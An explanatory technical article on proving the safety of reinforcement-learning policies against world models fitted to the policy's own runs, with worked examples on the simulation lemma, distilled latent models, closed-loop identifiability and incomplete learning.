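# Safety Proofs Against World Models Learned from the Verified Policy's Own Data

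## What is verification against a learned world model?

Verifying a policy means proving, or showing with a computed bound, that it meets a safety specification in a given model of its environment. The policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its actions, such as a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The specification states precisely what must not happen, or how rarely it may happen. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the model by hand from equations of motion or the rules of a communication protocol. Nobody can write a model of a kitchen or a busy road that way, so developers increasingly learn the model from recorded experience. This learned model, called a world model, predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action.

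A safety proof against a learned world model is a proof about the model. It applies to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate where safety depends on it, and the model's accuracy is limited by its training data. Very often, those data come from running the same policy that is being verified. This circularity also matters outside robotics, because proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would base trust in powerful AI systems on proofs against a world model.

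### States, policies and distances

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and collecting rewards. A *state*, s, describes the situation in enough detail to determine the chances of what comes next. An *action*, a, is what the agent does in that state. The *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the chance that the agent picks a in s; many policies always pick the same action in a given state. A *rollout* is a recorded run of a policy in the real environment or a model, written as a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A hat marks a learned quantity, so P denotes the real environment's transition probabilities and P̂ the world model's.

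Runs can be long, so most of the theory needs a way to express how much the distant future counts. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight once for each step of delay. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, mention a more concrete interpretation, in which the run ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that count. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, and 0.999 gives 1,000.

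With discounting in place, one can state how often a policy meets each situation. Its *visited distribution* is

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s in the real environment. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses this version, whose entries add up to one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, leave out the factor 1 − γ, so that their entries add up to the effective horizon. The difference is bookkeeping, but it is one reason why similar-looking bounds in different papers can be a factor of 1/(1 − γ) apart.

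The *total variation distance* measures how far a model's prediction is from the truth. Suppose a wheel slips on wet tile 30% of the time, but the model predicts 10%. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome gives their overlap, which is 0.1 for slipping plus 0.7 for gripping, or 0.8. The total variation distance is one minus the overlap, or 0.2. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It suits safety questions because it is the most by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event.

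### What goes into a verification and what comes out

Verification takes a policy, a model and a specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as proving that, from every initial state in some set, a given controller in a given environment produces only runs that satisfy the specification. Specifications are usually formulas of temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events. In the paper's example of an office robot, one clause forbids the robot to enter the conference room while the room is busy, and another requires it to visit the break room at some point. When chance plays a role, the formula includes a probability bound, such as requiring that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stay below 0.1.

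Verifiers differ in what they return. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes some that return a proof for every state in a region and others that return a counterexample, a concrete case in which the policy breaks the specification. Probabilistic methods return a bound on the failure probability. A newer family of tools maps the whole set of states in which the policy picks an unsafe action. Some attempts are inconclusive, because a tool that overestimates what the policy might do, to be safe, can produce bounds too coarse to prove or refute the claim. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification, the search for an input that violates the specification, guarantees nothing when it finds none.

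A verifier needs a world model only when it checks more than one step. Step-wise verification examines a single decision. In an example from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the tool checks that no sensor reading within a small band of noise makes the network choose "forward". This check needs no model of the environment. Multi-step verification has to show that no run ends in a collision, so it must compute the result of each action. Only three of the tools in the survey's comparison work over several steps. Multi-step proofs assume that the dynamics are known or can be approximated conservatively, and the survey lists the mismatch between model and world as an open problem.

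Probabilistic model checking is the clearest example of how to compute a failure probability from a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The paper first specifies the game's states, around 22,500 for the full version, and the probability of each move. Fixing a policy (which fruit to pick when the die allows a choice) leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. The model checker, Storm, then solves equations that relate the probability of winning from each state to the probabilities of winning from the states that can follow it.

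The tool COOL-MC connects learned policies to Storm. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains how COOL-MC builds the chain. The tool starts from the initial state, queries the policy in every reachable state, and adds only the states that the policy's chosen action can lead to. The chain therefore omits actions the policy does not take, and a verdict from it applies only to that policy.

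The board game is an easy example because its probabilities follow from a fair die and a printed rule book, whereas a learned model's probabilities come from data. *RECREG* (2026), a method for overriding dangerous actions during training, runs exact model checking on an empirical transition kernel, meaning transition probabilities estimated from experience. It also bounds the gap between the computed risk and the real risk, and the bound holds with a stated probability. According to the review of related work in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), other researchers have model-checked policies on dynamics learned by exploration, also with approximate guarantees.

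### What the model predicts

World models differ in what they predict, which affects how a specification can be written for them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) separates models that predict states from models that predict observations. A physical-state model works with positions, velocities, masses and friction coefficients. Developers typically rebuild the scene in 3D and tune the values by replaying real runs. In such a model, "the robot is below floor level" is a condition on one variable, which a verifier can use directly.

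A latent model predicts how a compressed, learned description of the state will change. Jiang splits the model into an encoder, which maps each raw observation to a simpler latent state, and latent dynamics, which predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Compression reduces the compute needed for long rollouts. But a proof in latent space is about latent states, so someone still has to show which of them correspond to a fall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that the compression can blur or drop information about hazards.

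Video models predict future camera images. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the policy picks an action from the current image and the model generates the next image. This repeats until the run ends, and a vision-language model then scores it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar evaluation of the Gemini Robotics policies inside the video model Veo, which included probing for unsafe behaviour. Such tests score a sample of generated runs, so they can only estimate how the policy behaves in the model, not prove it. As with a proof, whether the result applies to the real robot still depends on the model's accuracy.

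### The data loop

Any learned world model needs data, and the obvious way to get relevant data is to run the policy. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with a robot arm that stacks blocks, opens books and scoops peanuts. Adding verification gives the following procedure.

1. Run the policy π in the real environment and record the rollouts.
2. Fit the world model P̂ to those rollouts.
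3. Roll the policy out inside P̂, and use the model to improve the policy, to verify it, or both.
4. Deploy the policy, and go back to step 1 with the new runs.

Guo and colleagues use step 3 only for improvement. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and they credit 11.6 points to training on imagined runs. They also mix a large older dataset into step 2 so that the model does not overfit to a few new runs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes adding the verifier, but it is a research agenda and not yet a working system. The verifier would check the world model while the agent is still learning, correct the policy where necessary, and return a certificate that covers both the specification and the quality of the model.

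The value of a proof from step 3 depends on which policy it is about. In the *unchanged-policy case*, the model learned from data gathered by running the same policy that is being verified, which is called on-policy data. In the *changed-policy case*, someone has altered the policy since it supplied the data, for instance by training it further inside the model. The new policy may reach states or take actions that the old one did not. This difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the agent meets later is called distribution shift.

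An error bound in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has one term for the model's error on the distribution of the data-collecting policy, and another for the divergence between that policy and the one being evaluated. The divergence term is zero if the policy is unchanged, but it can be large if the policy has changed. This is because a model can match the runs of one policy and still have the wrong transition probabilities in states that policy rarely or never visits, as Dann and colleagues observe. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then chooses a shortcut it has seldom used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data may drive through it.

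Practitioners have encountered the same problem. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator that stays fixed while the policy changes makes most of its errors in the states the new policy visits. For that reason, the World-VLA-Loop system repeatedly retrains its model on runs of the latest policy.

Developers can easily verify a changed policy without noticing. The algorithm in *VLAW* ends with a policy update, so the policy it outputs has supplied none of the data. Verifying that policy in the final world model is therefore an example of the changed-policy case, however recent the runs. If developers kept the update because it scored well in the model, they also risk model exploitation, which means choosing behaviour that looks good in a model because the model is wrong about it.

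### The robot and the ledge

A four-state example is simple enough to work through by hand in both cases. A robot has to cross a floor. On each crossing it drifts onto a ledge with probability 0.001, and from the ledge it falls with probability 0.5; otherwise it recovers and reaches the far side. The probability of drifting depends on how this policy steers, while the probability of falling from the ledge is the same however the robot got there.

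Developers record 1,000 crossings. The robot reaches the ledge in only one of them, and it recovers. Such a record is not unusual, since with these probabilities about 18 in every 100 batches of 1,000 crossings contain exactly one visit to the ledge and no fall. The developers then fit a world model by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the transition probabilities that make the recorded data most probable. With so few states, the fitted probability of a move is the number of times it occurred divided by the number of times the robot left the state where the move starts.

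| Move | Real probability | Count in the record | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to far side | 0.999 | 999 of 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Floor to ledge | 0.001 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Ledge to far side | 0.5 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Ledge to fall | 0.5 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The zero in the last row does not depend on these particular numbers. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that the Markov chain most likely to have produced a recorded trace has only the states and transitions that occur in the trace, apart from any it could never reach. The record contains no fall, so the fitted model has no path to one. Storm, or any other model checker, would correctly compute the probability of ever falling in this model as exactly zero.

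## What does the proof show about the policy that supplied the data?

If neither the policy nor the environment has changed, there is a good case that the circularity does no harm. A proof about a policy needs a model that is accurate only in the situations the policy meets, and accuracy matters most in those it meets most often. The policy's own rollouts are drawn from exactly this distribution of situations, so no other data would suit the question better. The model may be badly wrong about what lies behind a door the policy never opens, but that error doesn't matter as long as the policy never opens it.

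### Why the policy's own runs are the right data

A short calculation makes the argument precise. Let F̂(s) be the probability, computed in the model, that a run from state s ends in failure. Let N(s, a) be the average number of times per run that the policy takes action a in state s in the real environment. If every run eventually ends, then

real failure probability − computed failure probability = Σ N(s, a) · Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · F̂(s′),

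where the first sum runs over states and actions and the second over next states.

We can see why by evaluating F̂ after every step of a real run. It starts at the failure probability computed from the model and ends at 1 if the run failed or 0 if it did not, so its average total change is the gap between the real and computed probabilities. F̂ does not change on average over a step that the model predicts correctly. Only prediction errors contribute to the gap, each in proportion to how often the policy encounters it, so errors in states that the policy never visits contribute nothing. Since F̂ lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the average number of steps in a run times the average total variation distance per step.

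Ordinary training also minimizes roughly the right quantity. Dann and colleagues split the maximum-likelihood loss on a policy's visited distribution into the environment's randomness, which no model can reduce, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by the policy's visits. This divergence is another measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the real one. They show that the weighted average bounds the error in the policy's computed value. Fitting a model to the policy's own runs therefore reduces the errors that matter for a proof about that policy, at least with enough runs.

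### Worst-case and average error

The classic result on this subject, the *simulation lemma*, does not use averages. It assumes that in every state the total variation distance between the real and predicted next state is at most ε, and that the predicted reward is off by at most ε_R. For rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the same policy in the environment and in the model then differ by at most

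ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

This bound applies to safety if failure is permanent, every step after failure earns a reward of 1, and the value is multiplied by 1 − γ. The scaled value is then the probability of failing before the run ends. The specification defines which states count as failures, so ε_R is zero and the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ).

Lobel and Parr showed in 2024 that this bound is loose when errors are large or horizons long. The usual proof adds a fresh ε of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after t steps. Their bound on the difference in value is

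1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which for failure probabilities comes to γε/(1 − γ + γε). With a discount factor of 0.99, or an effective horizon of 100 steps, the two versions compare as follows.

| Largest one-step error, ε | Original bound on the failure probability gap | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.91 |

No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, as Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example. In a safety version of it, a robot stands in a safe spot and the model predicts that it will stay there forever, but in reality it topples with probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.01, every one-step prediction is 99% right, yet the robot falls in about half of all runs. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, some training methods keep imagined rollouts under about ten steps because errors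 compound in this way. A verifier that has to cover a whole run cannot shorten its rollouts.

The lemma needs an error bound that holds in every state, which is a problem for a learned model. In the ledge example, the fitted model is right about the floor, but its prediction on the ledge is off by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. A crossing takes at most two steps, so the guaranteed overlap is 0.5² = 0.25, and the worst-case argument allows the failure probabilities to differ by as much as 0.75. The visit-weighted sum gives 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which is the actual difference and 1,500 times smaller than the worst-case bound. However, the developers could compute neither figure, because both depend on the real chance of falling from the ledge.

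### Verifying a distilled policy in a latent model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, built a verification method on average errors and showed how to estimate them from runs. They start with a policy that reinforcement learning has already produced, a neural network that acts on continuous readings such as the position and speed of a cart. A model checker cannot enumerate continuous states, so they train three further components on the policy's runs:

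- an encoder, which turns each real state into a short string of bits;
- a latent model, which gives the probabilities of moving from one bit string to another;
- a *distilled policy*, a simplified copy of the original that sees only the bits.

The VAE-MDP method uses between 9 and 16 bits per state, few enough for existing model checkers. It reserves some of the bits for safety labels such as "unsafe pole angle". A predefined rule computes these labels directly from the real state, so the encoder cannot merge a safe state with an unsafe one. This determines which latent states count as failures, provided that someone can write the rule. The rule is one inequality for a pole on a cart, but writing one for camera images could be a research problem.

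The next step is to measure the model's errors. The distilled policy runs in the real environment, and two *local losses* average the errors over the states it visits. The reward loss is the average difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss is

L_P = average of TV( encoded real next state, predicted latent next state ),

where TV is the total variation distance. The averages are over the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. This resembles the visited distribution but counts late steps as heavily as early ones.

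Nobody knows the real transition probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on L_P. At each recorded step, they take the probability that the latent model assigned to the latent state that came next and subtract it from one, then average the results. By their formula, about 33,400 steps are enough to bring the average within 0.01 of its true value with 99.5% confidence. The estimate is practical because it needs only one observed outcome per step, but it counts real randomness as error. For example, a latent model that gave the correct probabilities for a fair coin flip would still score 0.5.

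Finally, the model checker computes the failure probability in the latent model. The real and latent discounted failure probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits, are guaranteed to differ by at most γL_P/(1 − γ).

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, put the local losses into the training objective and distilled policies up to ten times faster. They applied the improved method, the WAE-MDP, to five standard control benchmarks with γ = 0.99. The last column below is the guarantee γL_P/(1 − γ), calculated from their measured losses.

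| Environment | What counts as failure | Latent states | Transition loss | Computed failure value | Guaranteed maximum average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Unsafe cart position or pole angle | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | Goal not reached before the episode ends | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | Goal not reached before the episode ends | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
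| LunarLander | No safe landing before the episode ends | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | Episode ends outside the safe angle | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a guarantee that they differ by at most 13 is empty. The transition loss would have to fall to about 0.01 just to bring the bound down to 1. The models are probably much better than the bounds suggest, partly because the loss estimate includes ordinary randomness. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the distilled policy's discounted return in the real environment with its return in the latent model. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 4.3, while the theory would allow up to 100. That is encouraging, but an experimental check on average reward doesn't turn the computed failure values into guarantees.

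The failure values are discounted, so later failures count for less. At γ = 0.99, a failure after 200 steps counts as 0.13 of a failure. LunarLander's value of 0.070 could therefore correspond to a much higher undiscounted probability of failing to land safely.

### From the average to a particular state

The guarantee covers only the distilled policy. The original policy needs the full continuous state to choose an action, so a model checker cannot run it in the latent model, which contains no such states. The guarantee also requires the losses to be averages over the distilled policy's visits. Because distillation changes the policy, new runs are needed to restore the unchanged-policy case. A developer who verified the distilled policy but deployed the original would have no guarantee from this method, even if the two looked similar in tests. In the 2023 experiments the distilled policies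 performed about as well as the originals, so deploying the distilled policy is often reasonable. But Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

A bound on the average gap across states gives a weaker bound on the gap at any one state. Suppose the average gap is at most B, and the policy spends a share ξ(s) of its time in state s. The gap at s contributes ξ(s) times its size to the average, and the other contributions cannot be negative, so the gap at s is at most B/ξ(s). For a state the policy visits one step in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times B. This is a problem for safety because a careful policy spends very little time in dangerous states, so the bound is loose there.

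Even at the starting state, a useful guarantee requires a very small loss. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that each episode has only one start, so dividing by the starting state's frequency means multiplying by the average episode length. Their bound on the gap at the start is L_P times the episode length times the effective horizon. The visit-weighted sum gives a smaller bound, without the effective horizon factor. Even so, for episodes of 200 steps, L_P would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee a failure probability to within 0.01. The four policies in the 2024 paper had measured losses between 0.48 and 0.78.

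That paper also compares the model directly with the environment. An agent crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries, with one learned policy for each exit direction and a planner that chooses between them. With nine rooms and three lives, the discounted success value was 0.43 in the latent model and 0.01 when measured in the environment. Part of this gap must come from timing, because the agent reached its goal in 70% of runs, but so late that discounting removed most of the credit. The latent value was too high in all five settings, by factors from about 1.8 to several hundred. The planner can bring the agent into rooms in situations that were rare or absent in training, so this isn't a clean test of an unchanged policy. It does show that a computed value can be far from the real one even when the agent completes many of its tasks.

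### Zero falls in 1,000 crossings

The ledge example has none of these complications, since its states are already discrete and the policy needs no distilling. The real failure rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one fall in 2,000 crossings. A robot that makes 100 crossings a day would fall about once every 20 days. The chance that 1,000 crossings contain no fall is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. So most teams that recorded 1,000 crossings would get a proof that the robot never falls.

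Simple counting gives a different answer from the same record. For n independent runs without a failure, one looks for the failure rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 1,000, this gives p ≈ 0.003. If the real rate were higher, more than 95% of such batches would include at least one fall. The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the robot falls in at most 3 of every 1,000 crossings. This statement is true here, and they need no model to make it. However, the runs must be independent and made under unchanged conditions, and the 95% confidence doesn't hold if the developers picked this policy out of many for its clean record.

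The more elaborate method does worse because the developers treated a fitted probability as a known one before they ran the model checker, which itself worked correctly. They had seen the robot leave the ledge only once. One safe departure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability of falling up to 0.95. If they had carried this uncertainty through the model, they would have multiplied an upper limit of about 0.0056 on the probability of drifting onto the ledge by an upper limit of 0.975 on the probability of falling off it. Each limit is set at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with 95% confidence. The product is about 0.0054, which is a valid bound but a weaker one than counting provides.

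A common way to avoid zeros in a fitted model is to add one imaginary observation of every possible outcome. The estimated chance of a fall from the ledge then becomes one in three, and the computed failure rate becomes about 0.0007. That happens to be close to the true rate, but the imaginary fall is the only fall in the data, so the computed rate depends almost entirely on a choice the developers made before looking at the data.

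Measuring the local loss would not have exposed the error either, because the ledge adds only about 0.0005 to the average. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) likewise observes that a region the policy rarely enters has almost no effect on a world model's training losses. Even if the measured transition loss were zero, the formula from the 2024 paper would leave a sampling uncertainty of about 0.039 at 95% confidence with 1,000 crossings, which is thirteen times the counting bound.

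### What does a model add to counting?

If we only want to know how often this policy fails from its usual starting point, the model may add nothing. Running a million rollouts inside the model, or replacing them with an exact calculation, removes the simulation's random error but adds no information about the ledge.

A model can estimate the failure rate better than counting failures can when failure is a rare combination of common events. Suppose that a different robot falls only if its wheels slip on three consecutive steps. Developers record 1,000 crossings of 100 steps each, with about 1,000 slips and no fall. Counting still gives an upper bound of 0.003. A model in which slips occur independently, 1% of the time, gives a failure rate of about 0.0001 per crossing. The data contain enough slips to make the estimate of the slip rate reliable.

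This result depends on slips being independent. If the floor is wet in patches, one slip makes another more likely, and the real failure rate could be many times higher. The developers can partly check this, because a record with 1,000 slips should contain about ten pairs of consecutive slips if they are independent, and hundreds if they strongly cluster. A good model helps by combining observations from different moments, assuming they follow the same rule, and the result is as trustworthy as that assumption. A neural network makes similar assumptions when it generalises from one state to another, but they are much harder to write down and test.

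Developers can also use a model to check properties that they did not think of when they collected the data. In the WAE-MDP work, the user can do this in the latent model without running the policy again. Counting allows this only for events that can be recognised in the record, and it does not explain a failure rate. A model checker can show which states and moves produce the failures, which may well be more useful for debugging than the rate itself.

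The policy's own runs therefore support some claims much better than others. They are well suited to estimating averages over ordinary operation. From 1,000 crossings, developers can estimate the share that take longer than a minute to within about four percentage points, and a model fitted to the same runs should reproduce that share well even if it is completely wrong about the ledge. An absolute error of 0.0005 hardly matters for that estimate, but it is as large as the quantity being estimated when that quantity is a failure rate of 0.0005.

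The number of runs limits how low a failure rate the developers can establish, unless they add assumptions like those in the slipping example. 1,000 runs without a failure are not enough alone to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.003, and establishing a rate of one in a million would take about three million such runs.

Even when the policy never changes, on-policy averages are a still weaker basis for the traditional kind of proof, which covers every starting state in a set. The bound B/ξ(s) is infinite for any state s that the policy never visits.

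## Why can more of the same data leave the model wrong?

The model's error about the ledge comes from a shortage of data, so more crossings would eventually correct it. The model can also be wrong about actions the policy never takes, and recording more runs of the policy does not reduce that error.

If the robot always steers left on the ledge, a million crossings give a precise estimate of the chance of falling after steering left but no information about steering right. This gap is obvious in a table with one row per action. It is easier to miss when the model is a formula or a neural network that returns a plausible prediction for any action. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as *closed-loop identification*, which means fitting a model to a system while a controller chooses actions in response to the system's state.

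### Two models that fit every run

Take a cart on a track. Its state x is its distance from the centre, its action u is a push from a motor, and its next state is

x′ = ax + bu.

The number a describes what the cart does by itself, and b describes the effect of the motor. In reality both are 1, so the cart stays where it is without a push, and a push moves it by u. Random disturbances would not change the argument. The policy is u = −0.5x, which halves the distance to the centre at every step.

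The developers now fit a and b to recorded runs. Since u is always −0.5x, any candidate model predicts

x′ = ax + b(−0.5x) = (a − 0.5b)x.

Only the combination a − 0.5b affects the prediction, and the data fix it at 0.5. The model a = 0.6, b = 0.2 also gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it fits every run as well as the true model does. So does every other model on the line a = 0.5 + 0.5b. Testing the model on fresh runs of the same policy doesn't help, because all these models make the same predictions there too. When several models fit equally well, many least-squares routines return the one with the smallest parameters, which here is a = 0.4, b = −0.2, a model in which the motor pushes the cart the wrong way.

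The table shows the factor by which x changes at each step, in reality and in the model a = 0.6, b = 0.2.

| Situation | Real factor | Model's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, u = −0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stronger policy, u = −2.2x | −1.2 | 0.16 |
| Dead actuator, u = 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the model, it can be proved that the original policy brings the cart from one metre to within a centimetre of the centre in seven steps, and this is also true of the real cart. Under the stronger policy, the model predicts that the cart covers 84% of the distance to the centre in one step. The real cart overshoots in that step and ends up 20% further from the centre on the other side. After ten steps it is about six times as far from the centre as it started. Any policy u = −kx with k between −2 and 8 is stable in the model, but only those with k between 0 and 2 are stable on the real cart.

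The last row matters even to developers who never change the policy. The model predicts that the cart drifts back to the centre if the motor fails, but the real cart stays put. A specification that requires the cart to return after a motor failure would therefore pass verification even though the real cart would violate it.

### The general condition

With several state variables and several actions, a and b become matrices A and B, and a linear policy is u = Kx. If the fitted matrices are Â and B̂, the model's prediction differs from the real average next state by

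[(Â − A) + (B̂ − B)K] x.

This is zero in every state exactly when Â + B̂K = A + BK, so the model only has to reproduce the system's behaviour under the policy. The errors in Â and B̂ can be of any size if the error in Â cancels the error in B̂ multiplied by K. With n state variables and m action variables, there are n(n + m) unknown numbers, and the closed-loop data fix only n² of them. For a robot arm with 14 state variables and seven motors, 98 of the 294 numbers would remain free.

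*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) gives a version for controllers that keep changing as the estimates change. It combines the state and action into one vector (x, u). A direction is *unexcited* if the squared movement of this vector along it, summed over all time, stays finite. The least-squares estimate converges to the truth in all excited directions, so any remaining error lies in the unexcited ones. The result assumes normally distributed noise and excludes a set of systems with measure zero. Every data point from the cart lies on the line u = −0.5x. The unexcited direction is perpendicular to that line, and the model's errors, −0.4 in a and −0.8 in b, lie along it.

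Data from a deterministic policy can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If the cart's motor cannot push harder than 1, the policy pushes with −0.5x near the centre but with a constant force further out. Runs that start far out then let the developers determine a and b separately, provided they know that the cart obeys a linear equation. A flexible neural network that isn't restricted to linear equations can fit the same runs and still be wrong about every action other than the policy's own.

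*On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (Polderman, 1986) showed that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the error usually leads to the wrong controller. When A is invertible and a model matches the closed-loop data under the controller that is optimal for the model, that controller is also optimal for the real system only if the model is the true one.

When A is not invertible, some errors leave the optimal controller unchanged. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. The first variable adds 0.3s times its value to the second, and the optimal controller's action cancels this effect exactly. The data therefore contain no information about s. The same controller is optimal for every s, so an error in s does not worsen control performance, but it can still make a safety prediction wrong. If the actuator fails,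 nothing cancels the effect, and with s = 100 the second variable jumps to 30 times the value of the first. A model fitted with s = 0 predicts no jump.

### The same ambiguity in learned world models

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) extends the analysis to latent models. If the policy's actions are a fixed linear function of the latent state, the data again determine only A + BK. If the actions also contain random noise with standard deviation σ, unlimited data in principle determine everything, but a model with an average squared error of δ on the policy's own actions can still have an error of δ/σ² on actions spread more widely around them (with variance 1). For σ = 0.1, that error is a hundred times as large. The theorem proves that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

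Their experiments show the predicted trend. With no noise in the training actions, the models accurately predicted the results of the policy's actions but were far off on other actions. When a planner used these models to choose among action sequences, the chosen sequence could end far from the predicted endpoint. With plenty of noise in the training actions, the planning error almost disappeared.

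Other kinds of learned model have related problems. Some developers train a model on video without recorded actions and have it infer the actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) points out that if the policy in the video is deterministic, the predictor can ignore the inferred action, since the current state already determines what comes next. The learned description of the state can also be wrong. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a training method recovered the true state of a simulated arm from random-walk data but not from the data of a goal-directed policy, which stayed in a small part of the state space.

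Varied actions are not always enough. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists a second requirement, that nothing outside the record influences both the action and the outcome (no unobserved confounding). A human driver may brake because of a pedestrian missing from the recording. A model fitted to such drives could associate braking with pedestrians in the road, and more drives would only strengthen that association. This problem doesn't arise when a policy acts only on recorded inputs, but it often does with human demonstrations.

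### Learning that stops early

Developers who keep refitting the model and improving the policy might expect the changing policy to supply the missing variation. The usual scheme, *certainty equivalence*, treats the latest fitted model as the truth, applies the policy that is best for it, and refits with the new data. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the theory back to Mandl, who proved in 1974 that the scheme finds the true model under an identifiability condition, which roughly requires any two candidate models to make different predictions whatever the controller does.

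*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies what happens without that condition in a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values. It proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a value that gives the right transition probabilities under the policy assigned to that value. The value can still be wrong, in which case its predictions for other policies may be wrong too. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same outcome in deep reinforcement learning, where a model and a policy can be consistent with each other while the policy is suboptimal in the real environment.

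How often this happens depends on the problem. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) simulates a simple case. A decision maker chooses a control x and observes θx plus noise, where θ is 2.5 but unknown to the decision maker. The best control is θ − 1, so the decision maker estimates θ by least squares and applies the estimate minus one. In 2,000 simulations of 10,000 periods each, the estimate settled on 1 in about 20% of cases, and the same cases were still stuck after 30,000 periods.

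When the estimate is 1, the control is zero, so the observation is pure noise and can't correct the estimate. As the estimate gets close to 1, the control shrinks, each observation becomes less informative, and the next estimate stays close to 1. Keskin and Zeevi call this *incomplete learning* and prove that it has a positive probability for a class of such control rules. It can happen even when the environment changes. When they let θ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate still settled on 1 in about 20% of the simulations.

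Game theorists call this resting point a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. Beliefs about what would happen off the path can be false, because no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because its managers expect the incumbent to start a price war. They could be wrong for decades without finding out, because the firm never enters. A policy that is optimal in a model fitted to its own runs is in the same situation, with the world model in place of the beliefs and the visited distribution in place of the path of play.

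### Bursting

A wrong model can also cause trouble after a long period of good behaviour. All the models on the cart's line a = 0.5 + 0.5b fit equally well, so small disturbances can push the estimate along the line without raising the prediction error. Suppose it drifts to a = 0.6, b = 0.2, and an automatic update then replaces the policy with u = −2.2x. The real cart starts to swing more and more widely. Data from these swings give a second equation, a − 2.2b = −1.2, which together with the old one, a − 0.5b = 0.5, gives a = 1 and b = 1. The controller recovers, the cart settles down, and the data become uninformative again.

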